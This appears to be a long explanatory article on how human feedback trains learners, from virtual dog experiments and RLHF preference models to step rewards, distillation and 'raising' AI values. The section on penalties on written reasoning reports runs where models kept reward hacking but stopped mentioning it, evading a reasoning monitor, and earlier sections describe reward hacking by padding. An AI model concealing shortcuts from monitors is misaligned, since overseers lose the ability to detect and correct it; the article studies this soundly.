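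The task used a three-by-three grid of square tiles. A virtual dog started at the bottom left and had to reach a house at the top right by going up the left side and along the top, without entering the four garden tiles at the bottom right. After each move, the participant chose a response on a scale from an electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, nothing and praise in between.

The dog could also walk in a loop: up, up, right, down, down, left. Four of these moves are individually correct, because three follow the path and the last leaves the garden. A person who judges each move separately will therefore reward four moves and punish two. If the rewards outweigh the punishments, a reward-maximizing dog should walk the loop forever and never enter the house.

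In the first experiment, 39 people responded to 24 separate moves, each by a different dog. Their feedback on the loop added up to +1.20 on average. Most of them also seemed to know that a dog would like this, since 35 of the 39 said it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. Judged by such answers, 36 of the 39 had made at least one loop that a dog would prefer to nothing. About two fifths followed the right-or-wrong pattern. Another two fifths rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, so a reward-maximizing dog could have earned praise by pacing back and forth.

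The second experiment tested whether people would withdraw these rewards as the dog improved, as Skinner's method requires. Each participant trained one dog, which the researchers had programmed to improve whatever the feedback. After two days of perfect behaviour, the loop was still worth +0.67. In a longer version with seven perfect days, the value fell to +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. People did reduce their rewards, but the correct moves along the path still earned about 0.43 each.

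The third set of experiments used software that actually learned from the feedback. Across three versions, 540 people each trained one learner for ten days. Some learners maximized reward, while others treated feedback as evidence about which behaviour the teacher wanted. People taught both kinds to stay on the path, but only the second kind learned to finish the task consistently. The results were similar when the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog.

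The reward-maximizing learners could have learned the task, since in simulations every algorithm learned it from a teacher that gave a large reward for reaching the house and punished wrong moves. But human teachers kept rewarding the intermediate steps even when the learner was exploiting those rewards. In the first version, they gave slightly larger rewards to learners that planned ahead, which were also best able to find a loop that earned net reward. Algorithms that were better at maximizing reward tended to be worse at learning what the human teachers wanted.

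Ho and colleagues used cartoon learners and designed the task so that the two hypotheses would make different predictions. When a learner has only one choice to make, praise for the right option works under either hypothesis. Participants also weren't told that they were teaching a machine, and being told might have changed their behaviour. But the finding held across several kinds of learner and feedback, and is strong evidence against treating people's praise as a quantity to maximize.

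### Feedback that depends on the learner

Praise can mean that a move was the best possible one, or only that it was better than usual. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this with another virtual dog and found that the same action could receive praise or a scolding, depending on what the dog had done before. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at a task and showed it behaving accordingly for two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of that route an average of 9.8, while those who had seen an alright dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8.

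The advantage, which GRPO estimates by comparing a group of answers, behaves like this in its general form:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

$Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policy $\pi$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the total it can expect if it follows $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. The action's advantage is the first minus the second. Suppose three actions lead to totals of 2, 5 and 10. The middle action's advantage is about +3 while the learner nearly always chooses the worst action, and about −5 once it nearly always chooses the best. A teacher whose feedback follows the advantage will reward a rough approximation at first and punish it later, which is much closer to Skinner's shaping than a fixed bonus is. The best action's advantage also shrinks to zero as the learner adopts it, so the rewards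 fade without a schedule.

MacGlashan and colleagues built this into an algorithm called COACH, which uses the person's feedback $f$ as if it were the advantage:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

$\theta$ stands for the weights that determine the policy and $\alpha$ for the learning rate. Praise makes the action more likely, and punishment makes it less likely. The software never adds up future praise, so the learner gains nothing by repeating a loop of actions to collect more. If the feedback matches the advantage on average, the policy converges to one that no small change can improve. A real teacher can only estimate the advantage by watching, so real feedback may not meet this condition.

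They also tried COACH on a small wheeled robot that chose a movement every 33 milliseconds. It learned five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. An older method called TAMER, which treats feedback as a sample of a fixed reward, learned the three simpler behaviours but not the two that the trainer built up from parts. In one test, the trainer gave TAMER many quick rewards for staying near a ball. A single further reward for staying then made the robot leave, because the smaller reward lowered TAMER's estimate of how much staying was worth. This was mainly a demonstration, since the trainer was one of the researchers and they did not count successes over repeated trials.

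### Assuming that people teach helpfully

If people use rewards to communicate, a robot might learn faster from everything they do by assuming that they are trying to teach. Several research groups proposed robots that make this assumption. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens when it is wrong.

In their example, a robot knows that it may walk on the pavement and has to work out from a person's demonstration whether it may also walk on the grass. A "literal" person just wants to arrive and, if grass is allowed, is equally likely to take either surface. A "pedagogic" person wants to inform the robot and, if grass is allowed, always walks on it. If the person takes the pavement, and both possibilities seemed equally likely beforehand, a robot that expects a literal person should put the probability that grass is forbidden at two thirds. A robot that expects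 a pedagogic person should be certain that grass is forbidden, and will be badly wrong if it was allowed and the person just happened to choose the pavement.

Milli and Dragan treat teaching as a game in which the person and the robot share one payoff, $U$, such as the accuracy of the robot's conclusion. They call the literal and pedagogic persons $H_0$ and $H_1$. The literal robot, $R_0$, is the best possible partner for $H_0$, and the pedagogic robot, $R_1$, is the best possible partner for $H_1$. The pedagogic person is someone who does at least as well with the literal robot as the literal person does. Three comparisons follow:

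1. $R_1$ is the best partner for $H_1$, so $U(H_1, R_1) \geq U(H_1, R_0)$.
2. $H_1$ does at least as well as $H_0$ with the literal robot, so $U(H_1, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_0)$.
3. $R_0$ is the best partner for $H_0$, so $U(H_0, R_0) \geq U(H_0, R_1)$.

Together they give

$$U(H_1,R_1) \geq U(H_1,R_0) \geq U(H_0,R_0) \geq U(H_0,R_1)$$

In the second and fourth pairs, the robot is wrong about the person. The fourth is never better than the second, so mistaking a literal person for a teacher is at least as bad as the opposite mistake. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust.

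That is true of the worst case, but it doesn't settle which robot to build. Suppose the four payoffs are 100, 60, 50 and 49. The pedagogic robot then gains 40 points if the person is teaching and loses only 1 if not. In general, if $p$ is the probability that the person is pedagogic, the pedagogic robot is the better choice on average when

$$p > \frac{L}{G + L}, \qquad G = U(H_1,R_1) - U(H_1,R_0), \quad L = U(H_0,R_0) - U(H_0,R_1)$$

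With those payoffs, $p$ has to exceed only 2.4%, but with payoffs of 100, 95, 90 and 50, it has to exceed 89%. The theorem fits both cases, so the choice depends on data.

The human data are less favourable to the pedagogic robot than the theorem is. They came from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points. Some people earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch their route and that they would also earn the learner's points. The second group visited more of the safe colours and sometimes looped over safe tiles, as if to point them out. Milli and Dragan then had both robots infer from each route which colours were safe.

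As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with literal people than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. With people who were teaching, the case the pedagogic robot was designed for, it also did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant. If that estimate is right, $G$ is negative and the pedagogic robot isn't worth using at any value of $p$.

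The pedagogic robot did better than the literal robot when software generated the routes from the pedagogic model, so its worse results with real people must come from how they differ from that model. One difference is that the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the people who had a reason to teach, while the literal model fit the rest better. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot would still have been ahead at 90%, so the mixture explains only part of the gap.

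Milli and Dragan also gave the robot a blend of the two models of people, which predicted people's routes far better but didn't make the robot's conclusions more accurate. A model can get better at predicting routes whose meaning is already obvious while getting worse at predicting ambiguous ones, which are the routes the robot mainly needs the model for.

The pedagogic assumption still helps when people choose their demonstrations as the model predicts and differ little from one another. An engineer could make these conditions more likely by training the teachers, or could check a sample of them first. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues' results, because taking praise to mean "that was right" is a fairly literal reading, while the pedagogic robot is built on the further assumption that a teacher would have done something else if the lesson had been different.

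### What a rater's choice means

Many developers of chatbots train them on human preferences. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. The developers fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score $r$, usually on the assumption that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

They then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. The formula is a theory of what raters mean, much like the two hypotheses about dog trainers.

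For complete answers, comparisons avoid some of the trouble described above. A rater may expect more as the chatbot improves, but both answers face the same standard. In terms of the advantage, $V$ cancels:

$$A^{\pi}(s,a_1) - A^{\pi}(s,a_2) = Q^{\pi}(s,a_1) - Q^{\pi}(s,a_2)$$

A rating out of five lacks this protection, since a 4 for an early version of a chatbot may mean something different from a 4 for a later one. When a chatbot's whole answer counts as a single decision, treating reward as an incentive and treating it as a comment on the answer both favor the same choice. The two can conflict again when agents act over many steps or receive feedback on individual steps, because a learner can then collect approval for steps that don't advance the task.

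Suppose a robot loses 1 point for every step and a rater compares two clips. In one, the robot takes three steps directly towards its goal, and in the other it takes three steps directly away. The robot loses 3 points in each clip, so a formula that sums each clip's rewards predicts an even split. Most people would surely prefer the first. W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in 2022 that people judge such clips by regret, meaning how much worse the behaviour was than the best available. The first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 6, three points for the wasted steps and three for undoing them. In their tests, regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did.

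Researchers can also influence how raters choose, so that their choices better fit whichever formula the training algorithm assumes. Stephane Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried showing people the quantities in the formula, training them to apply it, and rewording the question. All three methods had significant effects. The first requires knowing the true rewards, which a chatbot's developers don't, but they could use the other two. Milli and Dragan had made a similar suggestion for robots, to help people become better teachers instead of building more assumptions about teaching into the machine.

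## Tutoring feedback: answers, steps and explanations

A rater who picks the better of two answers doesn't explain what was wrong with the other. Tutors usually mark the line where a pupil's working went wrong, and often explain the mistake. Engineers have tried to give networks similarly detailed feedback, assuming that people learn more from it.

### What feedback does for people

Feedback improves people's performance on average, but it often lowers it. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*, pooled 607 comparisons between people who received feedback on a task and people who didn't. According to the Center for Evidence-Based Management (CEBMa), the comparisons came from 131 studies with 12,652 participants. The average effect was 0.41 standard deviations, which puts the average person with feedback ahead of about 66% of those without it. But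 in over a third of the comparisons, feedback lowered performance, and sampling error could not explain this.

The psychologist Edward Thorndike treated praise as reinforcement and criticism as punishment, so either should improve performance. In a later article, *Feedback Interventions*, Kluger and DeNisi object that this theory can't account for the harm feedback can do. They also found no average difference between news of success and news of failure. They argue that feedback that makes people think about themselves takes attention away from the task. Both praise and destructive criticism were less effective than feedback without such cues. A network has no self-esteem, so this cause of harm shouldn't carry over. Their explanation also mostly concerns motivation rather than learning, which limits its use to engineers.

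*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020), a newer analysis that is more relevant to learning, pooled 435 studies of students and found an average effect size of 0.48. The effect depended heavily on how much information the feedback contained. Simple reward or punishment had an effect of 0.24 and correction had an effect of 0.46, while feedback that also dealt with how the student was working had an effect of 0.99.

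Does it help to give feedback on every step? VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, compares several kinds of tutoring ("ITS" are intelligent tutoring systems). With an answer-based system, a student solves a physics problem on paper and types in the result. A step-based system checks each equation as the student enters it, and can give a hint. VanLehn's explanation for the advantage of steps is that a student who learns only that the final answer is wrong has to search a long chain of reasoning for the mistake. These are some of the average effects:

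| Comparison | Number of effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-based and no tutoring | 165 | 0.31 |
| Step-based and no tutoring | 28 | 0.76 |
| Dialogue about the reasoning within steps, and no tutoring | 26 | 0.40 |
| Human tutor and no tutoring | 10 | 0.79 |
| Step-based and answer-based | 2 | 0.40 |
| Dialogue within steps, and step-based | 11 | 0.16 |
| Human tutor and answer-based | 1 | −0.04 |

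The gap between 0.76 and 0.31 is the usual evidence for step-based feedback, but the two figures come from different experiments with different students and subjects, so subtracting one from the other can mislead. The same kind of subtraction implies that dialogue within steps is 0.36 worse than step-based tutoring, yet it was 0.16 better in direct comparisons. Only two effects come from comparing steps with answers directly. They are consistent with the gap between 0.76 and 0.31, but only one was statistically reliable.

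The measured benefit also depends on the baseline, and "no tutoring" here means studying the same content without a tutor. Steenbergen-Hu and Cooper (2013), in *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of intelligent tutoring systems*, reviewed studies of school mathematics, most of which compared the software with ordinary classroom teaching. They found perhaps a small positive effect, with averages below 0.1. So feedback on steps probably helps students more than feedback on answers, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. Step-based systems also give hints, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the feedback.

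### Outcome and process feedback

The machine-learning counterparts are outcome feedback, which judges only the final answer, and process feedback, which judges each step. VanLehn's explanation seems to carry over. If a model writes nine good steps and one bad one, GRPO gives all ten the same negative advantage. But a network can make thousands of attempts, and good steps will turn up more often in the successful ones. A student who does a dozen exercises can't rely on this averaging. Process feedback should therefore help a network less than a student, at least where attempts take little compute and sometimes succeed.

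Uesato and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using grade-school problems and a model with 70 billion weights. They trained one version of the model by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and fine-tuned another on worked solutions written by people. When the two versions answered by majority vote over many attempts, they got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% for the first and 22.3% for the second. But when people checked the solutions that reached correct answers, they found reasoning mistakes in 19.8% of the first version's and 11.4% of the second's.

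Fine-tuning on worked solutions is closer to demonstration than to a tutor's marks, so this comparison is an imperfect test of the borrowed idea. In a closer test, Uesato and colleagues trained reward models to choose the best of many solutions, using either people's judgements of each step or only whether the final answer was right. The results were again similar. The final answer was wrong in 14.1% of cases with the step-trained model and 14.8% with the answer-trained one. This time the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning was also similar, at 3.5% and 4.4%. The answer-trained model had apparently learned to recognise good steps without any judgements of individual steps, perhaps because recognising them is easier than working out every answer.

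Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete check exists, and process feedback otherwise. They mention education as a field where the steps matter. A pupil who reads a correct answer with a false derivation may learn the false reasoning.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI found a clearer advantage for feedback on steps in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). They used harder competition problems and far more human labour, collecting about 800,000 judgements of individual steps in 75,000 solutions. Their process reward model estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution. They then had a model write 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and compared methods of choosing one solution per problem. The process reward model chose a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, an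 outcome reward model for 72.4%, and a majority vote for 69.6%.

The two reward models had trained on different sets of solutions, so part of that gap could have come from the data. Lightman and colleagues controlled for this in smaller experiments where a large reward model replaced the human judges and the small reward models all trained on the same solutions. The models given process feedback still did better. Harder problems may explain why the gap was larger than in 2022. On hard problems nearly every attempt contains a mistake, so learning that an attempt failed adds little, but learning where the first mistake occurred is still useful.

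### Why step rewards failed in training

Lightman and colleagues used their reward model to choose among finished solutions, but not to train the model that wrote them. The distinction mattered when DeepSeek described how it trained its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. A preliminary version, R1-Zero, learned from simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. Its accuracy on a well-known set of competition problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without any reward for individual steps.

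DeepSeek listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gave three reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Judging whether a step is right is also hard, because automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labels don't scale. Finally, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, in which the model in training finds ways to score well without doing the task well. DeepSeek granted that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, but found the benefit in training too small to justify the extra computing. It published no figures for the failed attempts, so this is an experienced team's report rather than a controlled result.

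The third reason is the largest difference from tutoring. When a tutor writes "you forgot the minus sign", the student can compare the comment with what they meant to do and correct their understanding, or ignore the comment if it makes no sense. A step reward is a number, and the training software makes whatever earned it more likely. If the reward model wrongly rewards some kind of step, training will produce more steps of that kind.

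This can happen even when the scores are sensible. Suppose a reward model gives 0.9 to each sound step and 0.1 to a wrong one. A correct three-step solution totals 2.7, while a solution with ten trivial restatements of the problem and one fatal mistake totals 9.1. A learner that maximizes the total will pad its answers, for much the same reason that the simulated bicycle in the previous section rode in circles. If the score is instead the lowest of the step scores, the correct solution gets 0.9 and the flawed one gets 0.1, and padding doesn't help.

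Jie Cheng and colleagues tested this change in *Stop Summation* (2025). Training on summed step scores collapsed almost immediately. Training on the lowest step score gave results comparable to training on final-answer checks, in about 30% as many training steps. Results were best when a tenth of the problems also had an automatic check on the answer, which helped limit the remaining reward hacking. So DeepSeek's failure doesn't show that step rewards can't work. Much depends on how engineers combine them, and a reliable check on the final answer still helps.

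DeepSeek returned to judging the reasoning in November 2025 with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that writes proofs. A proof has no final answer to look up, and even a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model to read each proof, list its faults and give it a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1. It also trained a check on the listed faults, because a grader can give the right score while listing faults that aren't there. Using a lot of computation per problem, the system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a very difficult university mathematics competition. This fits the 2022 advice well. Going into 2026, the case for judging the reasoning was strongest where results couldn't be checked automatically, and this could be done without rewarding every step separately.

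### A penalty on written reasoning

Rewarding steps assumes that the written steps show how the model reached its answer, but training on them can make that less true. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. These shortcuts are a form of reward hacking, such as making a program pass its tests without solving the problem.

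Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not produce a production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention hacking less.

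The 61% is easy to misread. If the signs of hacking track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, there were 126 at the end. The hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it openly mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the drop in vocabulary must therefore have happened because the model wrote less about the hacks it still mentioned, or because it used such words less elsewhere.

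The incentive behind this is simple. Say that a shortcut passes the automatic check 90% of the time and honest work 40%, and that the grader subtracts 0.6 whenever it notices a shortcut. It always notices one that the reasoning mentions, but only one in ten of the others:

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0.40 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
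| Takes a shortcut silently | 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84 |

The penalty makes an open shortcut worse than honest work, as intended, but a silent shortcut is still by far the best choice. If the grader can't see the reasoning, both kinds of shortcut earn 0.84. This doesn't discourage shortcuts, but it removes the model's reason to hide them, so engineers can at least read about them and repair the tasks that allow them.

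Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had produced the same effect on purpose in 2025. They trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. The model kept cheating but stopped stating its intention, so the monitor missed the cheating. Dragan and Popa use their own incident to illustrate why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

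In 2011, Victoria Talwar and Kang Lee reported on three- and four-year-olds at two West African schools, one of which used harsh physical punishment. An adult told each child not to peek at a toy and then left the room. Children from the harsh school were more likely to lie about having peeked and were better at keeping up the lie. The schools may have differed in other ways, but a later experiment with 372 children aged four to eight varied the threat of punishment directly. Telling children that the adult would be pleased if they were honest made them more truthful. So did telling them that they would be pleased with themselves, which worked better when they expected no punishment.

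The comparison with a child who lies fits the incentives, since in both cases someone punishes the evidence of a misdeed more reliably than the misdeed itself. But it adds nothing to the explanation, because Google's result can be predicted from the table above without it. A child who lies has some idea of what the adult knows and tries to control it, while training can produce silence without any such idea, simply by making penalized text less likely. The comparison would also suggest the wrong remedies, since an appeal to a child's conscience has no obvious counterpart in a reward formula. Google's successful fix was to stop showing the grader the reasoning.

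### Written criticism

A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, which is why Turing objected to teaching a machine by reward alone. Written criticism carries much more, but the model has to be able to use it. The usual method is to let the model read the criticism and try again, then train it on the second attempt.

Xiaoying Zhang and colleagues did this in *Critique-GRPO* (2025). They found that models that had stopped improving under numerical rewards could solve some of the problems they kept failing when given a criticism of their attempt. In two models, training on both the first attempts and the corrected ones beat the other methods they tried by roughly 4 to 5 points on average. But a stronger model could write the criticisms, so the student may have gained from that model's knowledge as well as from the form of the feedback.

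*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem, because the criticism comes from the task. When a program fails, the computer returns an error message or shows which test went wrong. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes a program, and the computer runs it and returns a message.
2. The software shows the same model the problem again together with that message, and calculates how probable each word of the original program now seems.
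3. It changes the weights so that the model, seeing only the problem, gives probabilities closer to those it gave after seeing the message.

If $x$ is the problem, $f$ the feedback and $y_t$ the next word of the program, training moves $\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ towards $\pi(y_t \mid x, f, y_{<t})$. Unlike training with hints, this directly changes what the model writes without help. It also shows where the mistake is, because the feedback lowers the probability of the suspect words most.

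On a set of competitive programming problems, a model with 8 billion weights reached 48.8% with this method and 41.2% with GRPO, and the method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. GRPO used the same tests but received only a score from them, not a written message. Part of the benefit must come from the word-by-word comparison, though, because the method also beat GRPO on tasks that returned only right or wrong. On those tasks, it showed the model one of its own successful attempts in place of a criticism.

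This is closer to tutoring than a step reward is, because the model uses the content of the comment to reconsider its work. VanLehn reports in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that tutors respond to nearly every error but seldom find out what misconception caused it, so the student does much of the repair. The method likewise relies on the model to correct its own work, so a model that can't make sense of an error message will learn little from it.

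### A teacher that grades the student's own attempts

In ordinary distillation, the student model learns to imitate solutions that the teacher model wrote. It therefore practises on the positions a good solver gets into, and gets no help with the ones its own mistakes lead to. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solution and the teacher grades every word of it. The grade for the word $y_t$ is

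$$r_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The grade is zero if the student and teacher give a word the same probability, and about −3.9 if the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher would have given it 0.01. *On-Policy Distillation* (Kevin Lu and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) gives an example in which the words that began a wrong line of reasoning received heavy penalties. The wrong final answer received almost no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before. A step-based tutor would likewise mark the faulty equation and not the arithmetic that followed from it.

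The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, contains a useful comparison. Its developers took one student with 8 billion weights, already trained on a teacher's solutions, and continued in two ways:

| Further training | 2024 competition problems (%) | 2025 competition problems (%) | Hours of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 42.8 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 17,920 |
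| Grading by the teacher | 74.4 | 65.5 | 1,800 |

The student model graded by a teacher did better than the one trained with reinforcement learning, and used a tenth of the computing. But the teacher was a much larger model, and the table leaves out the great expense of training it. The student could also draw on the teacher's knowledge, while the model trained with reinforcement learning had to learn from whether its answers were right or wrong.

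Lu's team reduced this difference in an experiment. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it to teach a fresh copy of the model they had started from, so teacher and student had the same size and pretraining. The student caught up with its teacher in about a seventh to a tenth of the training steps. Detailed grades thus make learning much faster even when the teacher is no larger than the student, although the teacher still has to go through the slow reinforcement learning first.

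Lu describes this reward as impossible to hack, since a high score always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability. That removes the padding problem. But the reward measures how closely the student resembles the teacher, so a student can score perfectly while repeating the teacher's mistakes. A check on the final answer can correct those mistakes.

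## Upbringing: whether an AI's values can be raised like a child's

Software can check the answer to an equation, but there is no answer key for honesty or kindness. Developers usually teach such values late, in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a pretrained model into an assistant. Researchers use the word alignment for the work of making an AI's goals and behaviour fit what people want. Some of them think it should start much earlier, in something like a childhood. Their argument runs as follows:

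1. Children get lasting values from a caring upbringing that starts early, moves in stages and explains its rules.
2. Training a model is like bringing up a child in the ways that make this work.
3. A model will therefore hold its values more firmly if it learns them early, in stages and with reasons.

Each part of this argument needs its own test.

### The advocates' case

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the upbringing analogy. It compares aligning a model after pretraining to "putting lipstick on a pig". Users can get round such alignment with a cunningly worded prompt (a jailbreak), and further fine-tuning can undo it by accident. The paper proposes rewriting the pretraining text so that a model learns values and knowledge together from the first token.

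Aydin and colleagues propose presenting everything the model reads as the experience of a single "I", so the text of *Moby Dick* would follow a line such as "Today I'm reading *Moby Dick*". This "I" would learn about forestry from a kind grandfather who also talks about looking after the land, and would take part in conversations as a student, friend or relative. The material would grow harder, from simple definitions of honesty to historical cases of corruption and then to dilemmas in journalism, medicine and law. The researchers expect this to make a model's skills hard to separate from its values. They admit in a footnote that human comparisons can mislead, but reply that people are the only generally intelligent beings anyone has experience of aligning.

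Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, justifies the stages by pointing to children, who learn values at a level that suits their current abilities and remain constrained by those values as their abilities grow. A child who learns to avoid tantrums is likely to become a more responsible adult, and owners house-train a dog before its behaviour becomes too complex. Minai wants training to embed values so deeply that an AI would find violating them "mentally intolerable". Even then, he expects it to behave no better than decent people and trained animals, and sometimes to fail under stress.

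In *Raising AI*, Shah (2026) uses parenting mainly as a model for oversight, not for choosing training text. People would give an AI more autonomy in three stages: strict rules while its abilities are narrow, explanation and negotiation as they broaden, and partnership once it surpasses people in some fields. Shah calls this "borrowing the method, not the sentiment" and does not claim that an AI is a child. Experiments on training text can't confirm or refute the proposal, which depends on good behaviour under strict rules predicting good behaviour with more freedom. Parents can check for this over years as a child slowly changes, but a company may replace its model with a more capable one within months.

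The philosopher Amanda Askell leads the team that shapes the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. In an interview, *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026), she said that developers should at least teach models to be good "in the same way we teach people to be good". She is the main author of Claude's constitution, which explains to the model its position in the world and what matters, so that it can use judgement in hard cases. When she wonders where one of Claude's traits came from, she thinks of its training as she might think of a person's childhood. Her comparison supports giving a model reasons, but it has no bearing on the order of the pretraining text.

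The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik points out that people have always faced an alignment problem with their children. In *A Very Human Answer to One of AI's Deepest Dilemmas*, she writes that caregivers pass on the values of earlier generations and also protect children while they experiment and invent new ones. Children can reject their parents' values, and Gopnik thinks societies need this freedom because each generation faces a different world. This is hard to reconcile with the first premise. A company that wants its model to keep the same values under every kind of pressure wants something that parents rarely achieve and, on Gopnik's account, shouldn't aim for.

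The premise also has less evidence behind it than its familiarity suggests. In 2000 the psychologist Eric Turkheimer concluded from decades of twin and adoption studies that growing up in the same family affects behavioural traits less than genes do. This suggests that parents have limited control over how their children turn out, although traits are not quite the same as values. Most families in such studies are also fairly ordinary, so the finding doesn't show that neglect is harmless.

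### The lever and the machinery

The best-known objection to the second premise came in 2008 from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI. He retold a scene from a science-fiction series in which a captain boards an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. The captain pries off the lever that controls this ability and fits it to his own ship, which can then do the same. In reality the lever would be useless without the alien machinery it was connected to. Yudkowsky called this mistake the detached lever fallacy and thought people who wanted to raise an AI in a loving family were making it.

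Parents' kindness is a lever in this sense. It works on a child because evolution has built a brain that tends to return kindness for kindness, tests limits and absorbs a culture. A lizard lacks such a brain and would learn very little at college. Yudkowsky added that an AI that becomes kind if people raise it kindly must be more complicated than one that is kind regardless. Similarly, an animal that grows thick fur only in cold weather needs genes for the fur and genes that detect cold and trigger the growth, while an animal with thick fur all year needs only the genes for the fur. He concluded that anyone who can't build the simpler AI certainly can't build the other.

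Language models learn their responses through training, whereas Yudkowsky imagined programmers writing an AI's responses line by line. Pretraining text includes many accounts of how people react to kindness, insults and unfair treatment, and a model needs some grasp of those patterns to predict the next word. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar theory. It holds that a model in pretraining learns to imitate many personas, each with its own traits and values, because knowing what sort of person is writing makes text easier to predict, and that post-training then assembles the assistant from these personas. If the theory is right, a language model has some of the machinery that Yudkowsky thought was missing.

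That answers only part of the objection. Human text includes the reactions of cruel people and of murderous fictional robots, so the model learns those too. Moreover, even if a model can predict how a kindly raised person behaves, kind words in its training data may not affect it as they would a child. For example, if a model were trained on the grandfather's forestry lessons, the usual training loss would cover every word of the conversation, so the model would learn to speak the grandfather's lines as well as the grandchild's.

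Developers can also take the simpler approach of leaving out the relatives and writing text in which the assistant itself behaves well, as most of the experiments described below do. This is closer to Yudkowsky's AI that is kind regardless of how it is raised than to an upbringing, but the experiments can still test whether values last better when a model learns them early or with reasons.

### Early and late values

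In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues ran an early test of teaching values during pretraining by building human preferences into that stage. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the resulting models produced less toxic text than models that were trained on those preferences only in fine-tuning. The models had only about 100 million weights, and avoiding toxic language is a small part of having good values.

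Minder and colleagues have since run the most careful comparison that favours an early start. Their team includes Aydin and two of his co-authors on model raising. They had a language model write first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents that judged the content against a written constitution. Roughly half of the annotated text was harmful, and the rest was a random sample of harmless text. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the training text. The largest models had 3 billion weights and trained on 500 billion tokens.

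The researchers trained one model with the comments throughout pretraining, another with the same comments only in the final stage, and a third without them. All three then had identical post-training, in which the assistant used the same voice as the comments. The researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas unlike their training material, such as whether an AI should report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug.

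The model trained with comments throughout chose the risky, misaligned option 19 percentage points less often than the model given comments only in the final stage, and 18 points less often than the model with no comments. Adding comments late therefore made no improvement on this test. The model with comments throughout also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, while the others favoured learning and creativity. But for resisting jailbreaks, comments in the final stage worked at least as well as comments throughout.

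This is good evidence that timing can matter, though the label "early" is slightly inaccurate because the early model kept seeing comments until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore compared spreading the comments out with concentrating them at the end. The late comments also arrived while the learning rate was falling, so each could change the weights less. A better test of whether a network has something like a formative childhood would be to show a model all its comments in the first tenth of training and none afterwards. That model might do badly, given how readily networks forget.

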